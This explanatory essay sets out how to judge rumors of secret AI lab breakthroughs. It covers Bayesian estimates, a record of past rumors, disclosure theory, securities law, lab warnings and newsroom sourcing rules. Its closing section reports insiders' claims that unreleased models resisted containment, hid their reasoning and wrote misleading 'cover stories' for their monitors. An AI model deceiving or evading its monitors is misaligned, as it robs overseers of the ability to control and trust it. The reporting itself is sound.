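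An alarm from an employee whom the listener had picked in advance would be far more informative, because that employee has only a 0.5% chance of raising a mistaken alarm. If the same employee would speak up about a real breakthrough 10% of the time, an alarm is 20 times as likely when there is a breakthrough as when there isn't, and it raises a prior of 5% to 51%. A reporter who checks in regularly with the same few researchers therefore learns more from one warning than a reader who sees whichever warning went viral.

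The number of alarms matters too. With these numbers, a quiet year has 2.5 mistaken alarms on average, and about one quiet year in nine has five or more. Mills's two dozen sources on the fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI are far more than chance would explain, even with two labs of this size. But colleagues can pass a mistake on to one another, and a journalist working on such a story looks for worried people.

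### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

All four claims in a typical rumor (existence, success, danger and concealment) have to be true for the whole story to be true, so the story can't be more probable than its least probable part. Usually it is much less probable:

P(whole story) = P(exists) × P(works, if it exists) × P(dangerous, if it works) × P(hidden, if dangerous)

Multiplying the invented values of 90%, 60%, 20% and 50% gives 5.4%. A listener might think that none of those values reflects much skepticism and still be surprised by the result.

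Confirming one part of a rumor may do little to confirm the rest. If the company admits that the project exists, the probability of that part rises to 100%, but the probability of the whole story rises only to 6%. Altman's remark about an "unfortunate leak" did little more than confirm that Q* existed.

Details such as a code name, a frightened scientist and a cover-up make a rumor easier to picture than "the lab has a new method", and so perhaps easier to believe. But each added detail could be wrong.

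### What became of earlier rumors

Past rumors can help a listener choose a prior, and several of them now have fairly clear outcomes.

Before GPT-4 came out, Altman called the 100-trillion figure "complete bullshit" in an interview, Futurism reported. OpenAI never published the real number. In a 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). If they were right, the rumored number was about 55 times the real one.

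OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 20 months after the date Chen had given for the end of its training, and did not declare it to be AGI. Altman said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

BGR's *Rumors Are Swirling That OpenAI Is On The Brink Of AGI* covered the AGI rumors of early 2025 but also mentioned reports that training problems had put OpenAI behind schedule on its next big model.

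The rumor behind OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was a garbled version of a real result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) traces it to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had settled a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That question is not one of the prize problems, and the two men were working together privately, not for Anthropic. On September 6, when OpenAI already had its own proof, its researchers still believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. They learned otherwise only after contacting the pair to propose a joint announcement.

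One recent claim is still unresolved. 凤凰网's *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) ("Breaking: after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic's unreleased AI model is frighteningly strong") quotes a technology blogger named Chris, who says that Anthropic has two new internal models and that the next six months will bring a far bigger leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

| Claim | Date and source | What happened | Standing in December 2026 |
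|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will have about 100 trillion parameters | August 2021, Feldman in Wired | Altman denied it, and the Nvidia keynote suggested 1.8 trillion | Almost certainly false |
| GPT-5 will finish training in December 2023, and OpenAI expects it to be AGI | March 2023, Chen on Twitter | Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training it; it came out in August 2025 | False, though some employees may have expected AGI |
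| "AGI has been achieved internally" | September 2023, Jimmy Apples on X | No evidence appeared, and the post did not define AGI | Unresolved, probably false |
| Q* is a breakthrough that could threaten humanity | November 2023, Reuters' sources | The project was real and probably led to o1, which threatened nobody's survival | Partly true |
| OpenAI is developing a reasoning technology called Strawberry | July 2024, Reuters | OpenAI released o1-preview that September | True |
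| OpenAI is on the brink of AGI and superintelligence | Around January 2025, fans reading staff posts | Altman denied having built AGI; o3 came out in April | False as a claim about early 2025 |
| Two Millennium Prize problems have been solved | September 2026, heard at OpenAI | Two mathematicians had solved a related problem | False when heard, but based on real work |
| A lab has broken widely used encryption | November 2026, posts on X | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer methods; nobody has shown a break of RSA | Partly true |
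| Anthropic's internal models will bring a record leap within six months | November 2026, Chris | The deadline falls in late May 2027 | Unresolved |

These rumors are a biased sample. They are on record because they became famous, and rumors become famous for being dramatic or for coming true. Nobody keeps a list of the rumors people forgot within a week. Most of the famous ones are about OpenAI, so they provide less evidence about other labs.

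A list of rumors also leaves out breakthroughs that nobody leaked. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on a Sunday night in November 2026. Because Anthropic was about to go public, he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He did so that Friday, the day after the shares began trading, according to *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026). A lab can evidently keep a historic result secret for most of a week. If insiders keep quiet about most such results, the absence of a rumor is weak evidence that a lab has nothing.

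The nine rows were hand-picked, so a success rate calculated from them would be misleading. But a single case is enough to show that something can happen. A false number can spread for a year after the person who would know has denied it, and a real theorem can become two more famous theorems after a few retellings. The rows also suggest that claims about a project's existence hold up better than claims about its power or danger, though this is more tentative because existence is also much easier to confirm.

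### Do rumors deserve more credit in 2026?

The best argument for giving rumors more credit is that the labs now produce far more breakthroughs than they did in 2023. When Chen posted about GPT-5, no AI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 the labs' mathematicians and models produced solutions to two such problems within four days. One was a relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that this pace led people to suspect the labs had published only a fraction of their results. Aaronson added that many earlier rumors about mathematics at the labs had proved correct.

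In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior has gone up. To use invented numbers again, a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 1% to about 4%, but raises a prior of 20% to 50%. A listener in 2023 and another in 2026 could trust the same source equally and reasonably reach very different levels of belief.

A rumor can also now become true because someone acts on it. The claim that reached OpenAI on Tuesday, September 1 was false, but the company acted on it, and as a result its agents had solved one Millennium Prize problem by Saturday. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where word that a flaw exists may be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. He wonders whether merely knowing that an unpublished proof exists could now prompt people to spend millions of dollars on computing. This is a good reason to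 put a date in the claim, since "someone has solved it" may be false on the day a listener hears it and true by the end of the week.

The main reply is that rumors with a good record on mathematics may be less reliable about danger. A rumor about a theorem ends when somebody publishes a proof that a computer can check, so people who spread false ones risk being caught. Rumors of danger can seldom be tested so clearly. To be dangerous, an attack based on a theorem must also be fast enough, run on existing machines, and work against systems people use. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that even a proof that P equals NP would leave most cryptography only "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

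Some breakthroughs that sound threatening are reassuring. The caller in Aaronson's comic sketch asks whether a November proof about a relative of the P versus NP problem has broken encryption. The proof showed that certain algebraic calculations are hard, and Aaronson regards it as a step toward showing that P does not equal NP. Secure encryption requires P and NP to be different, though that difference alone would not make RSA safe.

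According to Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, US agencies said in early December that the AI companies' further discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use", though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That statement should make a listener much more willing to believe that the labs know of further weaknesses in encryption, but it is much weaker evidence that a lab can read RSA-protected messages today.

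Even a small chance that a rumor is true can justify a modest precaution. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organizations don't know which encryption methods they use. A bank could reasonably think the RSA rumor is almost certainly false and still decide to check which methods it uses.

### Looking for side effects

Outsiders who can't see a secret result can look for its effects on a lab's behavior, but ordinary business produces most of the same effects.

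Hiring is weak evidence of a breakthrough because a job advertisement shows what a lab wants to work on, not what it has achieved. A lab that suddenly recruits cryptographers may have found a cryptographic weakness, but it may also want to search for one or to protect its own systems. After Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July 2026, outsiders would have learned almost nothing from another vacancy for a cryptographer there.

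Heavy use of computing power can point to a large new model, but even that is ambiguous. Natural 20's *OpenAI Is Betting Everything on One Model*, a newsletter article, describes a memo in which Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, to free computing power for a major model code-named Spud. An outsider who had guessed this from the closure alone would have been right, but Sora's downloads had recently fallen by 45% in a month, and a company might close a shrinking app anyway.

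A single discovery is harder to spot than a new model. OpenAI's system produced about 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in its attempt on the Millennium Prize problems and several others. Willison calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. That is a lot of money for mathematics research, but it would hardly show in the accounts of a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

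Patents are even less useful. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and by then a lab may have replaced its models several times. Labs can keep a method as a trade secret instead, and nobody can patent a mathematical theorem. An application also doesn't prove that the invention works well.

People trust sudden silence more as evidence, largely because of one famous case. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was trying to build a bomb. He could check earlier issues and see that the whole subject had disappeared.

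Nothing so clear has happened in AI. 凤凰网 quotes the commentator Andrew Curran as saying that many lab insiders he knew had gone quiet since June 2026 and had become more nervous about the models they were testing. The article presents this as a response to Mills's story about frightened employees, so the story may have affected how Curran remembered an ordinary lull. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, when companies usually tell staff to be careful about what they say. And the labs were not silent, since they published hundreds of mathematical results that autumn.

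Later releases are the strongest of these clues, but they don't show what a lab had when the rumor spread. The release of o1, for example, showed what OpenAI could do in September 2024, not at the time of the Q* reports.

A company's own documents sometimes reveal a model before its release. In a July 21, 2026 post about a cyber incident, OpenAI mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo asked how this model related to the one Altman was reportedly showing to officials in Washington, and got no reply. Outsiders could be sure that a stronger model existed, but they couldn't tell whether it was the one Altman was reportedly showing.

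If a claim predicts a release by a certain date, the absence of a release by then is evidence against it. Chris's forecast of a record leap ends in late May 2027, but almost any good model could be called a record leap afterwards. Anyone who wants to test the forecast should write down now which results would count.

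## What a company's silence, denial or partial confirmation reveals

When reporters ask a lab about a rumor, its reply or silence is further evidence. On November 30, 2026, a few hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented on the claim that a lab could break RSA. To interpret that silence, a reader had to estimate how often a lab with nothing to hide would also stay silent.

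### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Suppose every lab has a safety score for its newest model, and all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Customers know the score exists, and a lab can publish it for free but can't fake it.

If labs' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every lab kept its score secret, customers would assume each lab had the average score, 50. Any lab with a score above 50 would do better by publishing it. Once those labs had published, the silent ones would average 25, so labs above 25 would publish too. This would continue until customers assumed that any silent lab had a score of 0. Economists call this process unraveling.

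What counts as bad news depends on the audience. Investors may welcome a powerful new discovery, so they could take silence to mean that the lab hasn't made one, while a regulator worried about dangerous models could take it to mean that the lab has. Listeners therefore can't use the theory to judge whether silence makes a rumor of a dangerous breakthrough more or less likely to be true, because the lab would like to show off the breakthrough and play down the danger.

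Unraveling also stops if disclosure could do harm. Publishing an attack on encryption could help thieves, and publishing a training method could help competitors, so a lab may keep even good news to itself.

In 1985 Ronald Dye identified another reason some firms can stay silent, which is that listeners may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose that a quarter of the labs never ran the safety test and can't prove that they didn't. In equilibrium, labs with scores above about 33 publish and the rest stay silent. The silent labs are the quarter with no score, whose models would average 50, and another quarter with scores below 33, which average about 17. Customers can't tell the two groups apart and assume 33 for both, so a lab with a score of 10 benefits from silence.

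More generally, if *p* is the probability that a lab has a score, the cutoff in this example is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The cutoff is 33 when *p* is 75%, 17 when it is 96%, and 0 when it is 100%, which is the original unraveling result. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed Dye's model further. Silence looks worse as listeners become surer that the firm knows something. By late 2026 everyone knew the labs had unpublished mathematical results, so a lab's silence about its research in general was hardly suspicious or informative. Silence about a specific claim, such as an RSA break, was closer to Dye's case, because most labs probably had nothing to report.

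Jung and Kwon also considered what happens when investors hear bad news from someone else. A manager who has been withholding milder news then has a reason to release it, but releasing it reveals that the earlier silence was deliberate. Anthropic was in a similar position when people feared an RSA break. Its actual result was much less alarming, but it kept to its embargo.

### "No comment" and denial in numbers

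These models assume that a firm can prove what it discloses. A lab without a breakthrough usually can't prove that, so listeners have to judge its words by how labs tend to behave. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of rumors like this one are true. Labs with a breakthrough answer "no comment" 90% of the time and deny it 10% of the time, while labs without one do so 60% and 40% of the time. Among 1,000 rumors, the replies would be:

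| Reply | True rumors | False rumors | Chance that the rumor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No comment" | 90 | 540 | 90/630, or about 14% |
| Denial | 10 | 360 | 10/370, or about 3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers. "No comment" raises the probability only from 10% to 14%, because most labs with nothing to hide say it too. A denial has a larger effect, but only because this example assumes that labs with a breakthrough rarely lie about it. Other habits would give quite different results:

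| How labs behave | After "no comment" | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 14% | 3% |
| Labs with a breakthrough deny it 30% of the time | 11% | 8% |
| They deny it 40% of the time, as often as labs without one | 10% | 10% |
| Labs deny every false rumor and answer "no comment" to every true one | 100% | 0% |
| Every lab always answers "no comment" | 10% | No lab denies anything |

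The labs in the fourth row never lie, and they can't keep a secret. To protect a future discovery without lying, a lab has to start refusing to deny *false* rumors now. The main drawback of this "no comment" policy is that the lab gives up true denials that would calm people down.

A listener should also check that the company replied at all. For example, Mira Murati's message to OpenAI staff about the coming Q* stories may have reached Reuters as a confirmation.

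### Neither confirming nor denying

US government agencies have turned the last row of the table into a formal practice, known as Glomar. The name comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. Howard Hughes provided the cover story that the ship would mine the seabed. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the federal office that helps people who request government records, explains that the secret came out after burglars stole papers from Hughes's office. When the press broke the story in early 1975, CIA director William Colby advised the administration to say nothing. Unredacted (2012), a blog about government secrecy, reports that the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA."

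A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, then asked for records of the CIA's attempts to talk news organizations out of publishing. The agency replied that the government's involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied". The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) compared this to withholding a document that says either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we do not". The judges sent the case back because the CIA first had to justify its reply publicly in as much detail as possible, but they did not forbid the reply itself. By then the government had revealed part of the secret in documents from a Los Angeles tax case. According to the D.C. Circuit's 1981 opinion in the same dispute, the Carter administration stopped refusing to confirm or deny in May 1977 and acknowledged the CIA's role.

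An agency's refusal to confirm or deny that records exist reveals nothing if the agency gives the same answer whether or not they do. OGIS notes that an agency that answers this way ordinarily doesn't search for the records, so its answer can't depend on what it would have found. A leak doesn't count as official acknowledgment, so an agency can keep refusing to confirm something that newspapers have already printed. Sam Altman was less careful in 2023, when he declined to comment on Q* but called the reports an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that they had some basis.

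A lab's "no comment" hides less than a government agency's because the lab usually knows whether the rumor is true, and because executives who deny some rumors on social media make their silence about others more informative. However, no court makes a lab explain why it won't answer.

Silence also lets other people invent the details. Bennett (2024), in a history of the Glomar project, describes how news outlets responded to the silence with conflicting stories. The Washington Post reported that the ship had recovered the whole submarine with its missiles and codes, though by most later accounts it raised only part of it. In 1981 the appeals court wondered whether the ship had a third, still secret purpose. The encryption rumor grew similarly while Anthropic kept to its embargo.

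### What gives a denial weight

If nobody can check a denial and nobody would punish the lab for lying, labs with a secret would deny rumors as readily as labs without one. Listeners would then learn nothing from a denial, as in the third row of the table.

A denial is more credible if a lie could be exposed and would hurt the speaker. Executives risk prosecution if they lie under oath. If a denial includes a dated prediction, outsiders can check that prediction when the date arrives. In January 2025, Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x" and said that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month and had not built it. Outsiders could check only the claim about deployment. A lab can also support a denial by letting independent experts inspect its records, although that is slow and exposes trade secrets.

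Labs can avoid lying by denying something narrower than the rumor. A lab might answer the RSA rumor by saying, "We have not discovered a new factoring algorithm." That could be true even if the lab had found a flaw in how some products use RSA, or had factored a smaller number by brute effort. Both kinds of result appeared in 2026. Newsroom America reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computers, with no new algorithm. In November Google DeepMind researchers reported that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in systems that used 1,024-bit RSA. Neither comes close to a general method for breaking 2,048-bit keys, which are based on 617-digit numbers.

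A narrow denial lets a lab calm most people in the short run without lying. Listeners should lower their belief only in the exact claim the lab denied, and they can ask why it didn't deny the broader one. The reason is often a lawyer's caution, so the omission is usually weak evidence that the broader claim is true. It becomes stronger evidence if the lab refuses to answer a direct follow-up question.

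### The law on silence and false denials

Anthropic has traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since November 19, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Its statements can now cost it money more directly, because people buy and sell its shares in response to them. The main US rule on such statements, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of any security, as well as omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The rule also covers shares in private companies, but a listing adds many investors who might sue.

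The leading case on rumors is Basic v. Levinson, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering, which had been talking to Basic since 1976. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, saying that the denials had kept the share price down.

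The justices held that a possible merger can be material long before the parties agree on a price, depending on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance that an unreleased model will make a lab's main product obsolete might be material, while a proved theorem with no commercial use might not be. The Court gave no formula for weighing these two factors, and it rejected the idea that a fact becomes material just because a company denies it. A false denial about a merely interesting result might therefore be legal under this rule, so investors' lawsuits give more reason to believe a lab's denials about its business than its denials about dangers to the public.

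The Court also allowed judges to presume that investors rely on the market price, and through it on the company's public statements. This presumption, which the company can rebut, makes it much easier for thousands of shareholders to sue together, and so makes a false denial more expensive. If the threat of such a suit cut the rate of false denials in the earlier example from 10% to 1%, a denial would lower the probability to about 0.3% instead of 3%.

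Basic v. Levinson also shows how a court may read a narrow denial. Basic had said it knew of no corporate developments that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. A lower court accepted this because the company might not have known of any leak about the talks. The justices read the statement more naturally, to mean that nothing was going on that would explain the trading. A lab can't count on an unusually literal reading of its denial to protect it.

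Silence is safer. The Court wrote in a footnote that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. It added that "no comment" might amount to an admission if companies used it only when a rumor was true, which is the case in the fourth row of the table. *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times article on the ruling, was more pessimistic and predicted that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation.

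At the Supreme Court hearing in Basic v. Levinson, Basic's lawyer objected that investors lose something if companies routinely say "no comment". A company may honestly believe that a rumor has nothing to do with its plans, and investors would like to know that. The loss is real, and it applies equally to frightened people who want a lab to say that it hasn't broken their bank's encryption.

In 2024 a unanimous Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but that a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out something essential, can. A lab that says nothing about a dangerous discovery is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that boasts about its safety record and leaves the discovery out. Langevoort (2025) regrets the Court's earlier footnote on silence. He argues that the Court took the requirement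 of a prior duty to disclose from an insider trading case, when it could have treated corporate disclosure separately.

Nasdaq requires listed companies to disclose material information promptly "except in unusual circumstances". A company may withhold the information if it can keep it confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate plans. If a rumor shows that the information has already reached investors, Nasdaq warns that "a clear public announcement may be required". Nasdaq also says a company may find it appropriate to deny a false rumor that affects its share price.

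The New York Stock Exchange is firmer than Nasdaq, whose wording leaves Anthropic more room to stay silent. In a 2015 version of its manual, the NYSE told companies to deny or clarify false rumors promptly and to answer true ones with an immediate, candid statement. A company that follows this advice can no longer keep a secret by answering every rumor with "no comment", because investors will notice which rumors it doesn't deny.

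Nasdaq can also question a company privately about unusual trading, and the company has to answer even if it is saying nothing publicly. The exchange keeps these answers confidential. Both exchanges' rules require a lab to answer only those rumors about its research that could matter to investors.

### Confirming only part of a claim

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the rumors about encryption. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. According to the companies, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

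Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which encryption methods were weak. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that the companies would not publish their techniques or the exact dates of the discoveries, and that their statement does not settle whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is affected.

When a lab partially confirms a rumor, it tells rivals and attackers that there is something to find, but it can also correct the worst exaggerations. The weaknesses almost certainly exist, because two companies admitted to them and the government had referred to the same discoveries three days earlier. The companies also ruled out the post-quantum standards, which makes it more likely that the problem lies in older methods, which include RSA.

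The companies could have said that RSA was safe and did not, which raises the chance that it is affected, but by less than it first appears. If people used only four methods and one was weak, clearing the other three by name would identify the weak one. To protect that secret, the companies have to leave some safe methods off the list as well, just as an agency has to refuse to deny having certain records even when it has none.

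Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. That seems right, especially since Anthropic's shareholders could sue over a material falsehood. But "immediate" limits the claim to the near term. The companies did not say that the weaknesses would stay harmless, and in the same statement they urged everyone to switch to the new standards faster.

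The companies' own plans are better evidence of how seriously they take the problem. Both said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, and outsiders will be able to test which methods the companies' public servers use, though not which ones their internal systems use. A company might also move early to follow government advice or set an example, so the new deadline doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are.

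### Briefing a few outsiders, or publishing

A lab that can't publish yet can show its evidence to chosen experts and let them describe it in general terms. By the afternoon of November 30, several people outside Anthropic were already contradicting the RSA story. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US government source who told New Scientist that the work was theoretical, and the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai, who said it would not threaten today's encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, who had read the findings, called them very significant but not a threat to RSA.

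Such experts have reputations to lose and no duty to promote the lab, so they are more credible than a company spokesperson. But the lab chooses whom to brief and what to show them. Experts who all read the same draft may also miss the same mistake. And they can report only on the result they saw, so none of them could say what else Anthropic had.

Each briefing also increases the risk of a leak. US rules restrict publicly traded labs from giving material information to selected investors before telling the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

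A lab gives up the most by publishing, because it can't take a method back once competitors and attackers have read it. Publishing also gives outsiders the best evidence. Green notes that the code for Anthropic's July attack on HAWK runs in only a few hours against the weakened challenge version, so a skeptic could check the claim in a day.

Even so, a publication doesn't show whether a company has found anything else. After the lattice papers came out, Ferreira (2026) correctly reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that they did not break RSA. The article's summary compared the rumors to crying wolf over what turned out to be sheep. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found other weaknesses "in recent months". Anthropic therefore very probably knew of some of them when it published the lattice papers,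 and anyone who assumed those papers were the whole secret was wrong.

### When a lab's own warnings cannot be checked

Labs also raise alarms themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it said it would release only a much smaller version because people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation or spam. Outside researchers could not test how dangerous the full model was. Some, including Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear to get attention.

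OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 is very weak by the standards of 2026. Critics have cited the episode ever since as a case of a lab raising a false alarm.

That is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had described its decision as an experiment in how to release such models, not as a prediction of disaster. People also did later use language models for spam and impersonation. But most people remember that a lab called a model too dangerous to release and then released it without obvious harm. That memory makes the next warning harder to believe, even if a different lab gives it for better reasons.

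The labs' warnings in 2026 are much more serious. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other critical systems. Most signers had presumably never tested the labs' strongest unreleased models, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks.

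The labs also had mixed motives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A lab that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Readers should therefore ask how likely the lab would be to issue the same warning if the danger were small.

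How much credibility a lab should lose after several warnings without visible harm depends on how often such harm would follow a real warning. Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful, and warn only of real dangers, or promotional, and warn to get attention. Suppose also that visible harm follows 5% of a promotional lab's warnings. If it follows 50% of a careful lab's warnings, three warnings without harm should reduce the listener's belief that the lab is careful from 50% to about 13%. But people who take a warning seriously may prevent the harm. If visible harm follows only 10% of a careful lab's warnings, the same three warnings should reduce that belief only to 46%.

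These numbers are also invented, but they show why people can disagree so sharply about the same record. Someone who thinks a real danger would have become apparent will see far more reason to distrust the lab than someone who thinks precautions work. The lab usually can't settle the argument by publishing its evidence, because that might help attackers.

In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research and how they had handled it. They said they test what their models can do to encryption before release because early discovery gives defenders time to act, and because cryptographers learn to trust a method by repeatedly trying to break it. They added that labs outside the United States are doing research too. These are good reasons to look for weaknesses and to tell the government first, but they don't help the public judge whether the weaknesses are as serious, or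 as harmless for now, as the companies say.

A lab could make some of its warnings checkable later by hashing a written description of a weakness, together with some random characters, and publishing the hash on the day it finds the weakness. Charles Hoskinson did this with the title of Anthropic's paper, but without the random characters. Releasing both later would show what the lab had written down and when, though specialists would still have to judge whether the danger had been real.

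## How news organisations report what they cannot verify

Most people learn of a lab's supposed breakthrough from the news, even if the rumor began as a post on X. Reporters usually can't test the model or check the proof, so the accuracy of their stories depends on how well they judge people and documents. The large news agencies publish rules for doing this.

### From the first call to the correction

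An editor has to decide early whether a source may stay anonymous. *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, a guide from the Associated Press news agency, allows anonymity only for vital material that the source won't provide on the record. The material must be "information and not opinion or speculation", and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. Ashford-Grooms (2025), an editor on the standards team at the US broadcaster NPR, explains that people with vital information may fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Lab employees who have signed confidentiality agreements and own shares in their company also have a lot to lose.

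Anonymous sources risk little if they are wrong, because readers don't know whom to blame. AP therefore tells its reporters to describe each source as specifically as they can, and to mention the source's motive when relevant. Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires reporters to reveal a source to their supervisor if asked on legitimate editorial grounds, so a second person can judge whether the source would know.

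AP also bans quotes from social media posts whose authors it can't identify, "no matter how pithy or amusing the tweet". That rule would have barred AP from quoting Jimmy Apples' post "AGI has been achieved internally" when it appeared, but not Sam Altman's joke about it a week later, because Altman's identity was known.

News organisations also decide how many sources to require. AP routinely wants more than one independent source for anonymous material. Reuters prefers at least two, but in exceptional cases it will run a story from one trusted source with direct knowledge, after a special approval procedure. Its reporters may not write "sources" if they have only one. Under an older edition of AP's rules, reporters had to hold a story while they looked for more sources, and Reuters similarly advises that "It's better to be late than wrong". This advice is hard to follow when a rival has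 the same story, as The Information did on the day Reuters published its Q* report.

Two sources are little better than one if both heard the story from the same colleague, so a reporter needs to ask each how they know. News sites can also make one story look like several. At 11:40 a.m. on November 30, 2026, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) summarized the magazine's story and credited it. About an hour and a half later, Newsroom America published another article that opened in nearly the same words but didn't name the magazine in its opening paragraphs. A reader who saw both articles and the original could easily have mistaken them for three independent reports.

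If a story depends on leaked documents, AP requires the reporter to describe, as far as possible, how they were obtained. Reuters had not seen the Q* letter and told its readers so, in line with its own rule to "Be explicit about what you don't know". Its editors could have held back the claim about the letter until somebody supplied a copy. The story would still have reported the project, which was real, without the letter, which the board probably never received. That is clear only in hindsight, though, and a strict rule of this kind would also block many true stories, because an employee willing to describe a document may be afraid to copy it.

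Reporters who cannot verify a rumor can sometimes find a public document that bears on it. Science and Technology Daily's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) ("Rumors that AI has broken important encryption stir the cryptography world") reports that the commentator Andrew Curran noticed a change in the schedule of a closed cryptography meeting at MIT that November. A session on interpreting Anthropic's results had become just a "discussion". Anyone with a saved copy of the page could have checked this, which made it better evidence than another anonymous source. The change suggested that Anthropic had results worth discussing, but it did not support the rumor about RSA.

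The newsroom also has to contact the company. Reuters tells its reporters to seek fair comment and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. Contacting the company can go wrong, as in the Q* story, where Mira Murati's warning to staff about the coming articles may have reached Reuters as confirmation. A reporter can reduce this risk by asking whether a source knew of the matter before the press inquiry. Narrow questions also help, because a company can evade "Is the rumor true?" more easily than "Has any of your models factored a 2,048-bit RSA number?"

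Reporters have to choose words that convey the right amount of doubt. Reuters warns that "fears", "hopes" and "insists" may suggest that the reporter is taking sides, and that "failed to comment" can imply a judgment about the company. Reporters commonly use "reportedly" to mark a claim as unverified, but a sentence such as "Reuters has not seen the letter" also shows readers which part of the evidence is missing.

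Reuters promises to fix its mistakes "promptly, clearly and comprehensively". This is harder for an agency than for a newspaper because other sites republish its stories. When Reuters stopped describing the Q* letter as a cause of Altman's firing, copies of the first version stayed online elsewhere. Agencies also update stories as they learn more, and without a note, readers can't tell whether a changed sentence was wrong or just out of date.

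### The Axios report of November 24

Mills's report on frightened employees at Anthropic and OpenAI relied almost entirely on anonymous sources, but on an unusually large number of them. More than two dozen people told her about debates inside the companies. They said that the strongest unreleased models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

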